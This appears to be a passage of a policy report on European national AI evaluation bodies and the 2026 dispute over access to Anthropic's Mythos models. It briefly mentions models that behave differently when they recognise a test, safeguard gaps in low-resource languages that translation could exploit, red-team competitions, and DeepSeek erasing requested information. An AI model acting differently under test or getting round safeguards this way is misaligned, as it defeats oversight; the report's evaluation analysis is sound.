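The most concrete early product Inria announced was a leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by their test results in French. Inria planned it with the government's AI coordination team, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, LNE and GENCI, the agency that gives France's researchers supercomputing time. One of the leaderboard's tests draws on questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam.

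The leaderboard is useful because many popular tests are in English, and a French school or ministry choosing a model needs to know how well it works in French. The leaderboard also makes developers compete on something French users care about. But exam questions measure general competence, and a high score doesn't indicate whether a model would help someone attack a hospital.

Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, cites DeepSeek as an example from the same period of a problem that exam questions would miss. The Chinese model seemed fast and cheap to run, but it also erased information that users had requested about the Tiananmen Square protests. Evaluators find that sort of behaviour only if they think to look for it. Alahari argued that many research teams were studying evaluation without coordinating their work, while new models came out every month. INESIA was partly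 a response to that complaint.

### Work on frontier models

The second mission, securing advanced models, could help the AI Office most, but little public information is available about it. Around the Paris summit, Inria contributed through INESIA to a report on AI's cybersecurity risks. France also supplied cybersecurity datasets for a joint test with other countries' institutes, according to InDiplomacy.

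Separately, ANSSI organised an exercise for the summit on the cybersecurity of AI systems. It was held at Campus Cyber, the French cyber industry's shared centre near Paris. ANSSI (2025) judged from the exercise that AI and cybersecurity specialists were keen to work together. The agency has also issued an opinion on what AI's recent progress in mathematics means for cryptography.

That opinion shows how a cybersecurity agency can contribute without running a model. When an AI system produces a new mathematical result, somebody has to work out quickly whether it weakens the encryption that governments and banks rely on. France has specialists who can do this, and the AI Office would have trouble hiring people as skilled. But expert analysis of a published result can't show what an unreleased model will be able to do.

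There is no public sign that INESIA has tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, or that a developer has given it a model before release. Its public record consists mostly of a list of respected members, some methods and a research programme.

SGDSN works in secret much of the time, so French agencies could have run tests that they never intend to publish. A lack of published results is therefore weaker evidence of inactivity for a body under SGDSN than it would be for AISI, which publishes a lot. Unpublished tests would help Europe only if the results reached Brussels.

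Another gap is that none of INESIA's four members specialises in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which are among the main dangers that frontier evaluators look for. France has this expertise elsewhere, for example in the armed forces' procurement agency and in the CEA, the atomic energy and research organisation. SGDSN is well placed to bring these organisations in. Roche told the defence committee that the national strategic review concentrates on four scientific fields, one of which is AI and another nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. Testing whether a model helps with a biological weapon requires people from both fields.

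INESIA could test open-weight models without anyone's permission. France has public supercomputers to run them on, and Inria and GENCI have put together the French part of a European scheme that gives researchers, companies and public bodies computing time. This work would be useful because open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by less than a year. A French team that tested each strong release would have complete access to models close to the previous year's frontier.

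It would also study models that the AI Office can't effectively recall. Warning hospitals and companies quickly is then one of the few useful responses left, and ANSSI already has that job in France.

### Inria's €13.5 million evaluation programme

On 22 September 2026 Inria announced a research programme on evaluating the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. The programme has a budget of €13.5 million under France 2030, the state's investment plan, according to *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from the French scientific information service LaLIST. Inria runs the programme as the national programme agency for digital research, which lets it organise work across French laboratories as well as its own.

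The new programme fits one of the missions Le Voyer named for INESIA in 2025, a research programme that Inria would lead, in this same role, and that would involve the whole French scientific community. It also has the same name as the "AI Evaluation" programme that Inria and LNE agreed to set up in May 2024, so the idea took 28 months to go from signed agreement to funded launch.

If a researcher costs about €100,000 a year, €13.5 million would pay for 27 people for five years. The real effort may be larger, because French research programmes of this kind usually pay for temporary staff and equipment, while permanent researchers stay on their employers' payrolls. That would make it a serious academic programme, but still much smaller than AISI, whose extra funding in October 2026 alone was roughly ten times the programme's €13.5 million.

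France has given some other digital research programmes more money than AI evaluation. The national AI research programme, which Inria leads with the CEA and the research organisation CNRS, has €73 million over six years, according to CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024). In June 2026 Inria and the state's investment secretariat (Secrétariat général pour l'investissement) launched a €25 million programme on reducing the environmental impact of digital technology, according to their *France 2030 : lancement d'un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable* (2026). Evaluation received a little more than half that amount.

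The sum looks better by European standards, at one and a half times the AI Office's €9 million tender for outside help with model risks. If the two sides coordinated, French researchers could develop methods for the Office's contractors to use, and the two sides would avoid both paying for the same work.

The money suits long-term research better than rapid testing before a launch. Academic laboratories are good at questions such as whether a benchmark measures what its designers think it does, or how to tell that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. AISI and other evaluators need answers to these questions. But researchers work towards publications and doctoral theses, which take years, while OpenAI gave AISI four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. A research programme can improve the tests that a rapid-response team uses, but France would have to create that team separately.

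### The advantages and costs of a federation

INESIA's founders deliberately gave it no legal personality. Le Voyer defends the design by arguing that the members can follow a common strategy without creating a new body, and that evaluation can't progress without access to the latest science. A separate agency would have needed offices, managers and a recruitment campaign, and would have had to compete for specialists with Inria, ANSSI and AI companies. INESIA, by contrast, launched eight months after the Inria–LNE agreement.

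INESIA can't sign a contract, employ anyone or hold a budget in its own name, so a developer that wanted to lend it an unreleased model would have to sign with another body. Inria and LNE are public establishments that can make their own contracts, while ANSSI and PEReN are offices of the French state. INESIA's launch announcements name two steering bodies but no director.

Access agreements depend on legal details like this one. A developer will want to know who may handle the model, who keeps the logs and who is liable if something goes wrong. AISI's incident in July 2026 showed that things can go very wrong. If LNE signed the contract, Inria's researchers and ANSSI's security staff would each need permission to take part. Lawyers can solve this with a standard agreement, as long as they write it before a model arrives.

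The same problem would come up if the AI Office wanted French help. The Commission could appoint LNE or Inria as an expert, but not INESIA itself. LNE might face questions about its independence because it sells testing services to companies. Inria, which calls itself a neutral actor, would face fewer such questions unless it had a research partnership with the provider.

Staffing is the bigger worry, because each specialist who works for INESIA has another employer and usually another job. According to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026), ANSSI is in heavy demand to assess products and systems that contain AI, and in August 2026 it was looking for a contractor to give a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations.

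The tender shows that ANSSI was still settling its method for evaluating AI 19 months after INESIA's launch. Outside review is good practice, and AISI had Britain's NCSC check the design of Zero Energy. But ANSSI looked outside INESIA even though LNE, a fellow member, specialises in evaluation methods. It may have wanted a reviewer with no stake in the result.

In May 2026, SGDSN's international director, Agnès Romatet-Espagne, told the defence committee that ANSSI wants to cooperate with the growing number of foreign partners that approach it, but only within the limits of its available staff (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 71*, 2026). If a serious cyberattack hit France during a model evaluation, ANSSI would presumably move people from the evaluation to the response. It would be right to do so, but an institute with its own staff wouldn't have to choose between the two.

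The Sénat puts SGDSN's funding for 2026 at €318 million, up €23 million, or about 8%. That sum pays for ANSSI and work against foreign interference, among other things, so we can infer little from it about spending on AI evaluation. It does show that the problem isn't a general shortage of funds. SGDSN could pay for a small permanent evaluation team with a fraction of that increase if the government made it a priority.

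It is less clear who would make that decision. SGDSN and DGE are used to working together, and Roche described a close partnership between them on economic security, but he also stressed that SGDSN coordinates and can't act alone. The two bodies could also disagree. If a test showed that a model from Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, was unusually helpful to hackers, SGDSN would care most about the danger, while DGE would also have to consider Mistral's competition with much larger American companies. A director with a clear mandate could publish the result or at least send it to the AI Office, whereas two steering bodies would have to agree first.

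The presidency also has an interest. In November 2026 Emmanuel Macron invited European researchers, practitioners and company representatives to a meeting on AI security at the Élysée, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). High-level attention helps an institute that needs staff and access, but it also means a foreign developer or a Commission official could reasonably be unsure whom to call in Paris about a dangerous model.

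In its report on France's national AI strategy, the Cour des comptes (2025) found that the government had carried out several announced priorities only to a very limited extent or not at all. The main examples were training and support for the industries that AI is changing most. The government had also launched the strategy's second phase, from 2023 to 2025, without first evaluating it. These criticisms concern the strategy as a whole and not INESIA in particular. They are still a reason for caution about INESIA, because it began with a similar kind of announcement and outsiders can't easily check its progress when it has no accounts or staff of its own.

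Institut Montaigne's two-step plan would have dealt with several of these problems. An authority with its own staff could sign contracts, build up experience and answer to Parliament for the results. It would also have cost more and duplicated some of the AI Office's work, since France has no power to regulate frontier models under the AI Act. As a cheaper compromise, the government could keep the federation but give it a director, a standard access agreement and 20 or 30 people whose only job is to test advanced models. That would match the likely number of technical staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

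### Secrets, and what can reach Brussels

The best argument for putting SGDSN in charge is that it can work with classified information. Roche told the defence committee that protecting defence secrets is part of SGDSN's purpose. It can bring together people who know how hostile states attack French networks and people who know how to test a model.

France also has places where researchers can do sensitive work. The state protects laboratories and industrial sites with about 1,500 restricted zones, according to Romatet-Espagne, and anyone entering one must first pass a check. An Inria team could use such a zone to run hacking or weapons-related tests without moving into an intelligence agency.

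The same arrangement could keep results from the AI Office, since SGDSN has no duty to report tests it runs for national security. Roche's description of French policy suggests that the government will sometimes prefer not to share information. He said that France refuses to depend even on its European partners in some fields but accepts mutual dependence within Europe in others. He did not place AI evaluation in either group.

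SGDSN seems to favour working with other national governments. Romatet-Espagne told the committee that it lacks the capacity to work with everyone, so it chooses countries with similar systems and concerns. She called Britain a close partner, said France was trying to bring Germany closer, and also named Australia, Canada and Singapore. She was talking about cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of war, and she also described France's work with EU bodies on these threats, so her remarks are only indirect evidence about AI. Still, it would not be surprising if France shared a finding about a dangerous model with Britain before sharing it with the AI Office.

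Secrecy doesn't rule out publication, however. SGDSN also runs Viginum, the service that detects foreign manipulation of online debate, which in 2025 published a detailed report on the disinformation operation Storm-1516 and formally attributed it to Russia. Roche told deputies that his institution had to become more open about such threats so that citizens and companies could protect themselves. If French agencies can publicly explain how a Russian operation works, they can probably also tell a European regulator that a model failed a test.

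French evaluators could share their results with the EU's AI Office without giving away much. The Office needs to know which model and version they tested, what kind of harm they looked for, how often the model succeeded and how sure they are of the result. It doesn't always need the test questions, which may reveal what France knows about a weapon or an adversary. With that summary, the Office could ask the provider for information or order its own evaluation. It would need its own evidence before imposing a fine, because a company has the right to contest a finding and can't do so without seeing it.

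Results from Inria and LNE should be easier to share, since most of their work isn't secret. Joint tests are harder, because one classified component can make the whole report classified. INESIA could avoid many of these problems by separating the secret part of a test from the rest when it designs the test, and by agreeing in advance on what goes to the AI Office and how quickly. There is no public sign of such an agreement.

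## National bodies in Germany, Spain and other member states

The German government started by building up AI expertise inside its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, and in 2026 added an institute for advanced models that has no power to regulate them. Spain started with a supervisor, AESIA, which it set up before the AI Act became law. Spain has done much less than Germany on advanced models.

### What the BSI tests

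The BSI says it has been working with the association of Germany's technical inspection agencies on requirements for AI in transport since mid-2019, well before ChatGPT was released. Software that reads traffic signs, for example, has to cope with bad weather, a damaged camera or a dirty sign. A tester can simulate these conditions in a set of images and measure how often the software still reads the sign correctly.

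The BSI has had an office at Saarland University in Saarbrücken since 2021. In the BSI presentation *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, Kühn (2025) puts the office's staff at about 30, in two units. One unit works on the security of AI and the other on evaluation methods and consumer protection. The BSI's AI work as a whole is broad and includes test criteria and tools, attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. Britain's AISI, by contrast, concentrates on the most advanced models and has more than three times as many technical staff as the Saarbrücken office.

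The BSI also takes part in two projects that evaluate general-purpose models. The first, MÖVE, began in January 2025 and helps public authorities choose a language model they can use responsibly and securely. Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's passports, runs and pays for it, with the BSI and a Fraunhofer research institute as partners. Like the French leaderboard, it is mainly useful to people about to buy or install a model.

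The other project, HEGEMON, is a research competition run by the federal cybersecurity research agency, the Cyberagentur. Each team builds a set of tests for particular security uses and adapts an AI model to those uses. The teams then evaluate one another's work, which includes attacking and defending the models. This design is clever because a team that tested only its own model could write questions that suited it. The Cyberagentur says the project also draws on assessments from the BSI, the German armed forces and ZITiS, which develops technology for the police and intelligence services.

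HEGEMON's organisers say it is needed because Germany and Europe lack ways to evaluate large models thoroughly and comparably. It should leave Germany with better tests and more people who can write them, but its main purpose is to find out whether a model is reliable enough for security work. A model that is too unreliable for that work can still be very useful to a criminal. There is no public sign that the BSI has tested an unreleased frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

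### Joint guidance with ANSSI

The BSI and ANSSI work together mostly on guidance. In 2025, Germany co-signed a French-led paper on AI's cyber risks. The paper builds on the 2023 guidelines for secure AI development led by the British and American cybersecurity agencies, and it includes checklists for organisations.

The two agencies have also written papers together. One lists specific measures that managers and developers can take to use AI coding assistants safely. Another applies "zero trust", the security principle that no user or component should be trusted by default, to systems built on language models. It has six design principles, each with examples of what could go wrong and how to prevent it. In Kühn's summary of the paper, blind trust in a model's output is dangerous, and running such a system without human oversight is inadvisable.

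The advice is sound, and it shows that France and Germany can agree on a technical position without waiting for Brussels. But it adds little to Europe's testing capacity, because an agency can write about coding assistants from published research and ordinary use of the products, without access to a model before release.

### A separate regulator for the AI Act

Germany made the Bundesnetzagentur, rather than the BSI, its main AI Act authority. The agency, which regulates networks such as telecoms and energy, became the market surveillance authority and single point of contact on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline.

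The Bundesnetzagentur says its responsibilities include AI systems in staff management, critical infrastructure and education, as well as banned practices and transparency duties in its areas (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Germany left other sectors to the authorities that already supervise them, so the financial regulator BaFin deals with banks, and the states' media authorities deal with media. A central unit at the Bundesnetzagentur coordinates the authorities and helps with difficult cases.

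The agency also runs a help desk and is setting up a regulatory sandbox, mainly for small and medium-sized companies. Officials there will tell companies which rules apply to a product and what they need to fix. This work does not require the agency to know the capabilities of upcoming models from developers such as OpenAI.

### Germany's new AI institute

Several groups had been asking for a separate institute. In Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025), KIRA, a centre that studies AI risks, proposes an independent scientific body with no regulatory role. Researchers at the AI research centre DFKI, the security centre CISPA, Oxford and Freiburg developed their own detailed concept. According to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum of DFKI warned against simply building another centre and adding to the fragmentation.

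Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the idea of a German AI institute gained wider attention through a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. The BSI held its own talks with Anthropic about the model. On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, decided to create the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, wanted it to test new models such as Mythos quickly and advise the government, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

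Germany's institute began as a "virtual" body with a core of existing capacity at the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the BSI handles "security" and the Bundesnetzagentur "safety". By early August the core was working and in contact with the AI Office and with counterparts in France and Britain. The digital and interior ministries formally launched the institute in Berlin on 31 August. They set it up jointly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). It is separate from the similarly named Institute for AI Safety and Security at the aerospace centre DLR, which researches subjects such as autonomous vehicles.

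DE-AISI has not yet published an evaluation of a frontier model, which is unsurprising after three months. Judging by public information, its contact with the AI Office gives it a better start than INESIA had, but this contact does not amount to an agreement to share results.

The government has also left the institute's scope open. The National Security Council seems to have had mainly cybersecurity in mind, but a broader institute has since been promised for a second phase. Proposals in the German debate would extend the scope to biological, chemical and nuclear risks and loss of control, making it similar to that of AISI's programme.

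Pralle and colleagues argue that the institute should also study models other than those the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their example is a model trained on genomes that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Such a model might not count as general-purpose, in which case the AI Office's powers over models wouldn't apply. A national institute could still study it, so this is one of the clearer cases where Germany could add something Brussels lacks.

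Another reason for national testing is that a government needs to know how exposed its own country is, while the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole. If German waterworks relied on control software that few other countries used, the German government would have a strong interest in testing whether a new model could break into it, and the AI Office would have less reason to build that test.

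### Can developers trust an institute run by regulators?

DE-AISI needs developers to share unreleased models voluntarily, but its two core agencies have enforcement powers. The BSI enforces information security rules, and the Bundesnetzagentur can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the Bundesnetzagentur's own supervision work requires it. A developer might therefore worry that revealing a weakness to German testers would lead to a formal request from the Commission within months.

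To address this worry, Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing confidential about a particular developer that a regulator could use. The BSI has already described DE-AISI as non-regulatory. But keeping information from the agencies is hard while their own staff do the institute's work, because those staff will still know what they learned about a model when they return to their agency duties.

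If DE-AISI applied the same rule to the AI Office, the Office would get only general remarks about trends, even when German testers had found a dangerous model.

The Code of Practice offers a partial way around this, since its signatories must pass outside evaluation reports on to the AI Office. DE-AISI could promise not to give developers' secrets to regulators, while always giving developers a full written report on its tests. This wouldn't work for companies that haven't signed the code.

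Developers seem to want an institute of this kind. Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026) records that OpenAI has lobbied for one in Germany and offered its experience from abroad. OpenAI may believe that competent government testers are good for everyone, and it may also prefer a scientific partner in Berlin to a regulator in Brussels.

A non-regulatory mandate doesn't guarantee access to models. Pralle and colleagues point to recent reporting that even AISI, despite its track record and American contacts, can have difficulty getting models before release. A new German institute has less to offer developers in return, at least until it has tests they can't easily run themselves.

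### Pay, legal form and a distant office

Germany's public-sector pay rules may be a bigger obstacle than its budget. Federally funded bodies generally can't pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, which makes it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, calls for a legal exemption and, in the medium term, access to classified material. It also recommends putting one ministry clearly in charge so that the institute can make decisions quickly. France's INESIA, which is led by two bodies, would not meet that condition.

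Most proposals put the annual budget between €60 million and €75 million, close to the £66 million a year that Pralle and colleagues give for AISI. The proposals come from outside the government, which has not promised the money. Even the lower figure would give the institute more than four times the total budget of Inria's evaluation programme every year.

Pralle and colleagues favour turning DE-AISI into a limited company owned by the federal government. Germany already has such a company in SPRIND, which funds risky innovation projects. A special law lets SPRIND decide for itself when it needs to pay above the usual rates, and lets it carry 30% of its annual federal allocation into later years. This flexibility would suit a testing body, whose priorities can change within weeks when a new model appears.

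A company could also sign an access agreement with a developer in its own name, which INESIA can't do. The government would keep control as the only shareholder, since it could appoint the director and give instructions. Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this legal form would achieve little by itself. Parliament would still have to write the exemptions into law.

Being in Berlin puts the institute close to ministers and to officials who handle secret material. But the BSI's AI office, CISPA, two Max Planck institutes and part of DFKI are in Saarbrücken, near the French border. Saarland lobbied hard for the institute and offered to help with the rent, while Bavaria campaigned for Munich. The government hasn't decided where to base the second phase. If it wants specialists to build tests together in a secure room, it will have to either persuade some of them to move or accept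 a second site.

### Spain's AESIA

Spain's supervisor, AESIA, is about three years older than DE-AISI. *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (BOE, 2023) approved its statute almost a year before the AI Act entered into force. The government wanted to be ready early and based the statute on the draft Act, which required each member state to choose a national supervisor. AESIA is a state agency with its own legal personality and assets, attached to the digital ministry.

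AESIA grew slowly. Its initial plan provided for 23 people in its first year and 41 from 2024, with staff costs of about €2.5 million in 2024. Six of the 41 posts were for "técnicos", or specialists, and nine were secretarial. The plan was not designed to staff a laboratory, though some of the managers and advisers may well have technical skills too.

AESIA's employees worked from home until February 2025, when they moved into temporary offices in A Coruña, in north-western Spain (AESIA, 2025). In December that year the agency expected to have 55 staff within the next quarter. By then it had taken part in some 20 EU working groups and received more than 500 enquiries from the public about the proper use of AI (AESIA, 2025).

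AESIA helped the digital ministry create Spain's first AI sandbox, and it has published practical guides to the AI Act that draw on that experience. The guides are probably its most useful work so far. The Act requires companies to manage risks and keep records, and a small firm with no compliance department needs somebody to explain what that means for its product.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). Under a government bill that reached parliament in June 2026, AESIA would share supervision with existing authorities, such as the Bank of Spain and the data protection agency. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), the government's presentation of the bill, describes AESIA's role as "arbiter" among them.

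AESIA's spending plans are the best guide to its priorities. In August 2026 the government let it commit about €6.7 million between 2026 and 2028, mostly for outside help, as set out in Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026):

| Purpose | Total, 2026–2028 |
|---|---|
| Administrative support | €2,250,000 |
| University chairs in AI | €2,000,000 |
| Setting up and running a sandbox | €1,527,180 |
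| Agreement with a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela | €300,000 |
| Agreement on testing in real-world conditions | €300,000 |
| Agreement on AI security | €200,000 |
| Case-management software and other services | €155,000 |

The security agreement gets 3% of the total, an average of less than €70,000 a year. Administrative support gets eleven times as much. The security agreement's share might pay for one researcher, but it would not pay for a test network like Zero Energy.

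AESIA originally planned to do more on advanced models. One of its departments was to support the creation of a Spanish AI safety institute and draw up a research programme with institutes abroad. The same department was responsible for the agency's "ideas lab". When the lab opened in April 2026, its roughly 30 experts were to study AI's relation to women, children, disinformation and work, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026). These are reasonable subjects for a supervisor, but there is no public sign of the safety institute.

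There is also no public sign that Spain's AESIA has tested a general-purpose model. La Moncloa's *AESIA* (2024), a government presentation, envisaged that the agency would help the AI Office evaluate Spain's own state-backed models. That would be a good way to learn, because the Spanish government could give testers access to the models, their training data and their developers without asking a foreign company. But these models are much weaker than the best American ones, so the results would be of little use for understanding frontier models.

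### Why supervising products is different from testing frontier models

AESIA and the Bundesnetzagentur both have technical work to do, but inspecting hiring software relies on different kinds of evidence from evaluating frontier models. A good inspector of hiring software may therefore need more than some extra training to move on to frontier models.

An inspector can test a recruitment tool by sending it 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the tool shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the inspector has good evidence of discrimination. If it shortlists equal numbers, that is fairly good evidence that the tool doesn't discriminate in this way. A tester of medical software can similarly compare its diagnoses with those of specialists on scans that weren't in its training data. In both cases the product's purpose determines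 what to measure.

A frontier model has no single purpose, and the dangerous uses are ones the developer never intended. If a model fails to break into a test network, it may be too weak, but the tester may also have given it poor tools, too little time or an unclear goal. A failure is reassuring only if the tester has made a serious effort to help the model succeed. That takes people who know how attackers work and a secure place to run the test, and a product inspector normally has neither.

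Supervisors can still test general-purpose products for narrower problems. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority asked four chatbots for voting advice on behalf of voters with different views. More than half the time, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first. The authority needed only ordinary access to the chatbots and a clear idea of what fair advice would look like, not a cyber range or an unreleased model.

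A supervisor's greatest advantage is that it can learn what happens after a product is released. It receives complaints and reports of serious incidents, and it can demand a product's documents. If recruitment tools from five companies, sold in three countries, all began rejecting older applicants, each national authority would see a faulty product. If the authorities shared their findings and discovered that all five tools used the same model, the AI Office would have a good reason to question the model's provider.

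That kind of evidence usually comes only after someone has been harmed. It will also be scarce for a while, because the EU has postponed most rules on high-risk systems. But AISI has no comparable evidence of how models perform in thousands of ordinary businesses, and a new laboratory in Berlin would not have it either.

### Other member states

Unusually, Italy has made its national cybersecurity agency, ACN, a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, through a law of September 2025. The AI Office could therefore borrow ACN's specialists directly when it investigates an AI system it supervises, whereas it would have to bring in specialists from France's ANSSI as outside experts. There is no public sign that the Office has borrowed ACN's specialists.

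In September 2025 Ireland divided the work among 15 authorities, with a central office to follow. Its arrangements matter more than those of most countries its size because several large AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. But supervising a company's products there gives Irish officials no special right to test the underlying models.

Bulgaria's contribution comes from INSAIT, a publicly supported AI research institute in Sofia, rather than from a regulator. INSAIT worked with ETH Zurich and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI on COMPL-AI, a set of tests published in 2024. The researchers translated the AI Act's broad requirements, such as robustness and fairness, into measurable ones and tested 12 language models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

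COMPL-AI relied mostly on existing benchmarks and publicly available models, so it could not have revealed dangers before a model's release. Unlike INESIA and DE-AISI, it has published scores for named models that other people can check. Small teams can evidently do useful evaluation work on tasks that don't require secrets or privileged access.

The main bodies compare as follows:

| Body | Type | Started | Staff | Tests frontier models? | Published work | Link to the AI Office |
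|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INESIA, France | Federation of public bodies | 2025 | None of its own | No public sign | Methods, language-model leaderboard | No known agreement on sharing results |
| BSI's Saarbrücken office, Germany | Part of a cybersecurity agency | 2021 | About 30 in 2025 | No public sign | Security guidance | Mainly through DE-AISI |
| DE-AISI, Germany | Evaluator | 2026 | From the BSI and Bundesnetzagentur | Planned | No evaluations yet | In contact since summer 2026 |
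| Bundesnetzagentur, Germany | Supervisor | 2026 (AI Act role) | – | Not its job | Guidance for companies | Germany's contact point |
| AESIA, Spain | Supervisor | 2023 | 55 expected in early 2026 | No public sign | Guidance for companies | Supervisory cooperation |
| INSAIT, Bulgaria | Research institute | 2022 | – | Public versions only | Scores for 12 models | No formal role |

### What small states can do

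Officials from Poland and Lithuania visited Spain's AESIA in A Coruña in September 2026 for advice on applying the AI Act, as part of an EU-backed project described in Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026). This kind of knowledge is easy to share because the law is the same in all three countries. A Spanish procedure for inspecting a high-risk system needs little more than translation to be useful in Lithuania.

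Frontier testing is harder to share, and very expensive for a small country to do alone. A smaller population doesn't reduce the cost of building a test network or hiring a specialist in biological weapons. An institute with an annual budget of €60 million would cost about 70 cents per person in Germany and more than €20 in Lithuania.

Lithuania could get most of the same information from another country's tests without spending that money. A model that can break into a German company's network can probably break into a similar Lithuanian one. If 27 countries each built an institute, they would compete for the few people in Europe who can do the work, and each would ask the same developers for access. Small states would be better off with a guaranteed right to see other countries' results than with institutes of their own.

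Smaller member states currently have no right to see what other countries' institutes find. Even Germany depends heavily on what foreign institutes are willing to share until its own is ready, as Pralle and colleagues point out, and Lithuania has much less to offer in return. If French or German testers found that a new model could attack hospital networks, a small country's cybersecurity agency would need the warning within days, with enough technical detail to act on it. The AI Board meets too rarely to pass on such warnings in time.

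In return, small states could test safeguards in their own languages. A developer that trains its safeguards mainly in English may leave gaps in languages with few speakers, and Lithuanian or Bulgarian testers are well placed to find them. Anyone with a translation tool might be able to use such a gap to get around the safeguards. The testers could start with a few skilled people and ordinary access to public models, and a larger institute could then repeat their attempts on an unreleased version.

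## The 2026 dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos models

On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. The partners Anthropic named were all American. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months before it could test a Mythos model, and no French or German public body has reported using one.

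Press reports often just say "Mythos", but several versions were involved, and their histories differ:

| Model | Who could use it | European public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 50 organisations at first, with about 150 more from June | AISI tested it in April and May |
| Fable 5 (June 2026), a more restricted version of Mythos 5 | The public, except during an American ban in June | Same access as the public |
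| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Approved organisations | ENISA was testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (by September 2026) | Approved organisations | In September ENISA didn't have it and, reportedly, neither did AISI |

### Who had Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic distributed the model through Project Glasswing. At the launch it named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026). About 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also joined. Partners ran the model on their own software to fix weaknesses before attackers obtained a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

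Britain's AISI was the only European body known to have access to Mythos Preview for evaluation rather than defence. It published its results on 13 April, six days after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, but the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed in attacking well-defended systems.

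In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower results are better evidence of progress.

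Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said the agency had learned how the model worked through personal discussions with its developers but had not been able to test it (*Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026)). ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic.

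The EU had no obvious legal remedy because Mythos Preview was not available on the EU market, as Heise's *AI security model only for the USA?* reported. Laura Caroli, who took part in drafting the AI Act, told Politico that this was why the EU had been sidelined. The Decoder pointed to an exception in the EU's guidelines, under which a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there. Nobody tested that argument, and the Commission could not have taken enforcement action on it before August.

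Not every US agency had access either. On 21 April Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the US civilian cybersecurity agency, which helps protect banks and power plants, did not have Mythos Preview. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, was using it, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly testing it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, so CISA, much like the BSI, had information from the developer but no model to test.

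### How France's cybersecurity agency judged a model it didn't have

On 30 April Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, testified under oath to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. The chairman asked whether ANSSI had been able to evaluate Mythos. Strubel said it had no access and, like most observers, relied on indirect accounts, which called for some caution (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026)).

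He saw Mythos as an important but predictable step, with other developers already reaching similar levels. He thought it could credibly help a human attacker find flaws and write code to exploit them. But he said a person still had to run the whole attack, which meant understanding the network and putting the steps together.

AISI's results, published two weeks earlier, suggested otherwise on that last question, since Mythos Preview had sometimes finished The Last Ones by itself. Strubel may have discounted this because its network was small and weakly defended, which would have been reasonable. But ANSSI, the national agency he heads, couldn't test the model on a harder network to settle the matter. He therefore had to rely on other people's evidence when advising parliament on one of the most important questions about Mythos.

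The French cyber industry had the same problem. In May, Campus Cyber (2026) judged, largely from AISI's analysis, that the model's performance gain was probably real, but made that judgement subject to an independent European assessment. INESIA, which France had created 15 months earlier, seemed a likely body to provide one, but Strubel mentioned it only in connection with another problem, the lack of any method for giving AI systems security guarantees comparable to those for ordinary software.

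### Pressure from Brussels, and OpenAI's offer

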